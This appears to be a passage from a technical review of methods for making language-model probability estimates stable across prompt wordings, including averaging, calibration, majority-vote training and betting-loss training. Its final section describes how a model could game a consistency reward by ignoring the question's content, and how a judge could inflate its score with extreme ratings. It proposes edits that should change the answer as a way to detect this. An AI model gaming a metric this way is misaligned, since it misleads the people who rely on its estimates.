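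Testing whether stable answers deserve more trust requires comparing stable and unstable answers from the same model. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which answers that a model repeated across variations were more likely to be correct. Agreement therefore seems to be some evidence of accuracy, although Tan and colleagues found errors that recurred every time.

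*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B gave nearly coherent probabilities for statements about capital cities. On comparisons where it was uncertain, its median guaranteed loss to a bettor was 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B had a median loss of zero on all three subjects, although it is unlikely to have been more accurate about mountains. Nearly all its answers were extremely confident, which makes some kinds of contradiction rare whether or not the answers are true.

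### When averaging over prompts helps

Averaging over wordings reduces random error but not a bias that all the wordings share. Each extra wording also helps less than the one before. If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of s, going from n wordings to n + 1 lowers the expected squared error by s²/[n(n + 1)], so adding the second wording lowers it ten times as much as adding the fifth.

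For example, with a shared bias of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the typical error is:

| Wordings | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

Four wordings are a sensible default here, because going from four to sixteen quadruples the number of queries and lowers the error by only 0.010. Using more is worthwhile if the estimate is close to a decision threshold or the wordings disagree a lot. If near-copies of one prompt share most of their errors, four very different wordings may be more useful than sixteen similar ones.

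Averaging estimates across wordings can lower squared error and still produce more wrong decisions. Suppose the correct answer is yes, and two wordings give it probabilities of 0.55 and 0.20. With a decision threshold of 0.5, only the first leads to the right decision. The average of the two probabilities, 0.375, has a squared error of 0.39, which is lower than the mean squared error of the two separate estimates (0.42), but it leads to the wrong decision.

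Dragonevskiy found a possible case of this when adjusting an untrained model's probabilities to make them coherent. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of two wordings of the same question. With only 206 pairs across both kinds, the fall could be due to chance.

A single bad prompt can also distort an average. If three formats give the correct answer a probability of 0.60 and a fourth gives it 0.05, the mean is 0.46. A majority vote would still choose the correct answer, and the median probability would still be 0.60. But both methods would ignore the fourth format even if it were the one that was right.

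### Five methods side by side

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025), the first large comparison of these methods, tested eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It varied only the formatting, such as capital letters and separators. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples, and the spread was the accuracy gap between the best and worst of ten formats.

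| Method | What it does | Spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each label's average log probability over a batch of questions | Lower on 6 of 8 models | Higher on all 8 |
| Format averaging | Averages the label probabilities from several formats | Lower on 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains the model further on examples in many formats | Lower on 1, higher on 1, no clear change on 6 | Much higher |
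| Fine-tuning with a consistency penalty | Also penalises different probabilities for the same question in two formats | Higher than without the penalty | Lower than without the penalty |

A fifth method, which penalises answers that change when random words are replaced, ranked last for the quality of its answers.

Fine-tuning on varied formats taught the models the tasks but barely made them more robust. New combinations of familiar formatting features made little difference to either result. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy was lower than with the ordinary prompt.

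Batch calibration performed best and needs almost no extra computation, but it assumes that each label is correct about equally often. If 90% of the correct answers are "yes", a good model should have a high average log probability for "yes", and subtracting that average pushes uncertain cases toward "no". When Seleznyov and colleagues made the most common answer correct 90% of the time, batch calibration's performance fell more than any other method's. Bhatt and Ivanova's correction avoids this problem because it uses a balanced set of questions with known answers.

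Many providers don't reveal token probabilities, so Seleznyov and colleagues used majority voting for two larger models. On ten tasks, voting reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. Even without voting, both models were much more stable than Llama 3.1 8B, whose spread was 16 points.

### Training a model on its own majority vote

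A majority vote can also replace the answer key in training. Hejabi and colleagues gave a model each question in 4 to 15 formats and took the answer it chose in more than half of them. They then trained it to give that answer in every format, skipping questions where the vote was tied. An additional loss term pulls the model's probabilities in formats where it is less confident toward its probabilities in the majority formats where it is most confident.

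On 11 datasets, this training method raised Qwen2.5-3B's agreement between pairs of formats by 11.6 percentage points on average. It also raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and missed cases, by 8.9 points. Training on the majority answer alone produced nearly the same gains (11.7 and 8.4), so the extra term added little.

The vote helps when the majority is right more often than a typical format. With two possible answers and nine independent formats, the majority is right 73% of the time if each format is right 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. The results fit this. On StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, agreement rose from 85% to 97% and F1 rose from 85 to 96. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87%, but F1 fell from 11.5 to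 10.0.

The gains mostly carried over to formats not used in training, and grew as the model trained on more formats. They also carried over to other datasets, with F1 rising in 74 of 80 combinations. But those combinations excluded the three training datasets on which the method had failed, and the researchers used labelled questions to choose which version of each trained model to keep. Without labels, it would be hard to tell whether a new dataset would behave like StoryCloze or like WiC.

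### Why a consistency penalty may not transfer

The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 others with new tasks and new wordings. Mixing several wordings of each question at random raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points compared with using one wording. The first few wordings brought most of the benefit. A companion paper, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), slightly favoured batches that each use a single wording, so the best way to batch wordings probably depends on the model.

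Adding explicit rewards for consistency seldom helped. One method penalised differences between the probabilities a model gave under different wordings. For the two Llama models, this method produced the smallest differences of any on familiar tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new ones.

Another method, CoIN, trains a model to have similar hidden states for different wordings of the same question and different hidden states for different questions. This worked when the text included the answer but largely failed when it contained only the question. Across training methods, the separation between questions on question-only text had a correlation of 0.38 with accuracy, so it looked like a good training target. In the thesis, retraining two models directly for this separation increased it sharply but lowered the average score by 0.4 points for one model and 4.4 for the other. The same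 could happen if Oesterheld's correlation, also 0.38, were turned into a training goal.

The thesis then changed how the model combines what it learns from each wording. Training adjusts each parameter by a gradient, and for 57% of one model's parameters at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions. The proposed method, Prompt-TIES, works in three steps:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each wording and set the smallest 20% of its entries to zero.
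2. For each parameter, choose the direction with the larger total push.
3. Average only the gradients that point in that direction.

If three wordings change a parameter by +0.6, +0.5 and −0.5, ordinary training averages them to +0.2. Prompt-TIES discards the −0.5 and averages the other two to +0.55. A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes entries at random in the first step and scales up the rest to compensate.

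The thesis measured the variance in each question's score across wordings. It left out questions that a model got wrong under every wording, because constant failure would otherwise count as stability. Compared with random mixing, Prompt-TIES reduced this variance from 0.114 to 0.067 for Llama3.2-1B and from 0.124 to 0.056 for Qwen3-0.6B, while average scores fell by 2.2 and 0.7 points, respectively. Prompt-TIES had no such advantage for the two larger models, which were trained by adjusting a small set of added parameters.

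Those figures come from scoring written answers. When the answer was instead taken to be the option with the highest probability, the variance fell only from 0.165 to 0.151 and from 0.064 to 0.063. The improvement may therefore not extend to estimates read from token probabilities.

None of the methods came close to eliminating the gap between the best and worst wording, which Sadrieh and Štefánik found was still 40% to 57% of a model's performance. Newer models are less sensitive to wording to begin with. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that, for three models with 20 billion parameters or more, average accuracy on three benchmarks had a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points between prompts.

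### Training on betting losses

Dragonevskiy trained models to avoid guaranteed betting losses instead of rewarding them for agreement between wordings. The argument for this is that ordinary training teaches a model to imitate its sources. Suppose half the authors in the training text believe a claim and half reject it. If believers wrote 60% of the text in one style and 40% of the text in another, a perfect imitator will give the claim a probability of 0.60 or 0.40, depending on the style of the question. More data won't close this gap, because the style predicts what the author believes.

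The training minimises

task loss + λ × guaranteed profit + μ × (p − t)²,

where p is the model's probability for a statement and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The profit is what a bettor with one unit to stake could be sure of winning, as in Andrews and Sarkar's study, from a statement and its negation or from the same statement in two formats. The last term applies only to statements whose truth the researcher knows.

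The first version, which left out the last term, reduced the median profit on negations from 0.331 to 0.003 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with training on the task alone. But accuracy fell from 86% to 79% on new facts and from 95% to 70% on chains of reasoning. Two of the four runs did no better than chance on the chains. Some of the trained models had learned to answer 0.5 to everything, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but no longer matched the facts.

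Adding the last term mostly prevented this. In ten new runs, the median profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for ordinary training, and the average profit across formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83%. Without the betting term, the last term improved the answers to negations but not the agreement between formats. In a second model, Phi-3.5, the benefit extended to a negation phrase not used in training, with a median profit of 0.005 instead of 0.126.

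The results were less stable for a model with 7 billion parameters. One of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts, though this did not happen in four further runs with a weaker betting term or a stronger truth term. The method also depends on statements whose truth is known, so for a forecast decades ahead, the training can make the answers consistent with each other but cannot itself make them accurate.

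### Edits that should change the answer

A model can satisfy a reward for consistency by paying less attention to the question. It may then ignore a new fact as readily as a new adjective, and tests that use only harmless edits would record this as an improvement. To detect it, testers also need edits that change the right answer. The directional tests of Ribeiro and colleagues are an early example. For the question of whether project X will finish before Y, a balanced set might look like this:

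| Edit to the prompt | Correct response |
|---|---|
| "Has met seven of its ten deadlines" becomes "has hit seven of its ten deadlines" | No change |
| "Has met seven of its ten deadlines" becomes "has met three of its ten deadlines" | The estimate falls |
| "Before" becomes "after" in the question | p becomes 1 − p, if a tie is impossible |
| The prompt adds a favourable inspection, which projects that finish first receive three times as often | The odds triple, so 0.50 becomes 0.75 |

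The harmless and meaningful edits should change about the same number of words, so that a model can't distinguish them by how much text changed. Testers should also keep both kinds out of the training data and run them before and after training.

Suppose harmless edits move a model's estimates by 0.06 on average before training, and meaningful edits move them by 0.24 in the right direction. After training, the figures are 0.01 and 0.02. The model looks six times as robust, but it has lost most of its ability to respond to evidence, and meaningful edits now have only twice the effect of harmless ones, down from four times. Both averages are worth reporting, because a model that hardly responds to anything could still have an excellent ratio.

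Oesterheld's measure has a similar safeguard because it compares variation between rewrites with variation between different critiques. But it counts any variation between critiques as a good sign, even if the judge gives high ratings to bad ones. Oesterheld notes that a judge could also improve its score by giving more ratings of 0 and 1. Edits that should move the rating in a known direction would expose both problems.

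Training can use such edits too. CoIN does something similar when it pushes apart the model's representations of different questions. Dragonevskiy also trained a small network to find contradictions to bet on, and included decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. No bet on a decoy can guarantee a profit, and the network learned to place about 75% of its stakes on genuine pairs, up from about 50%. Decoys matter because a model that learned to make every similar-looking pair of statements agree would give the same estimate for a project that met seven deadlines and one that met three.
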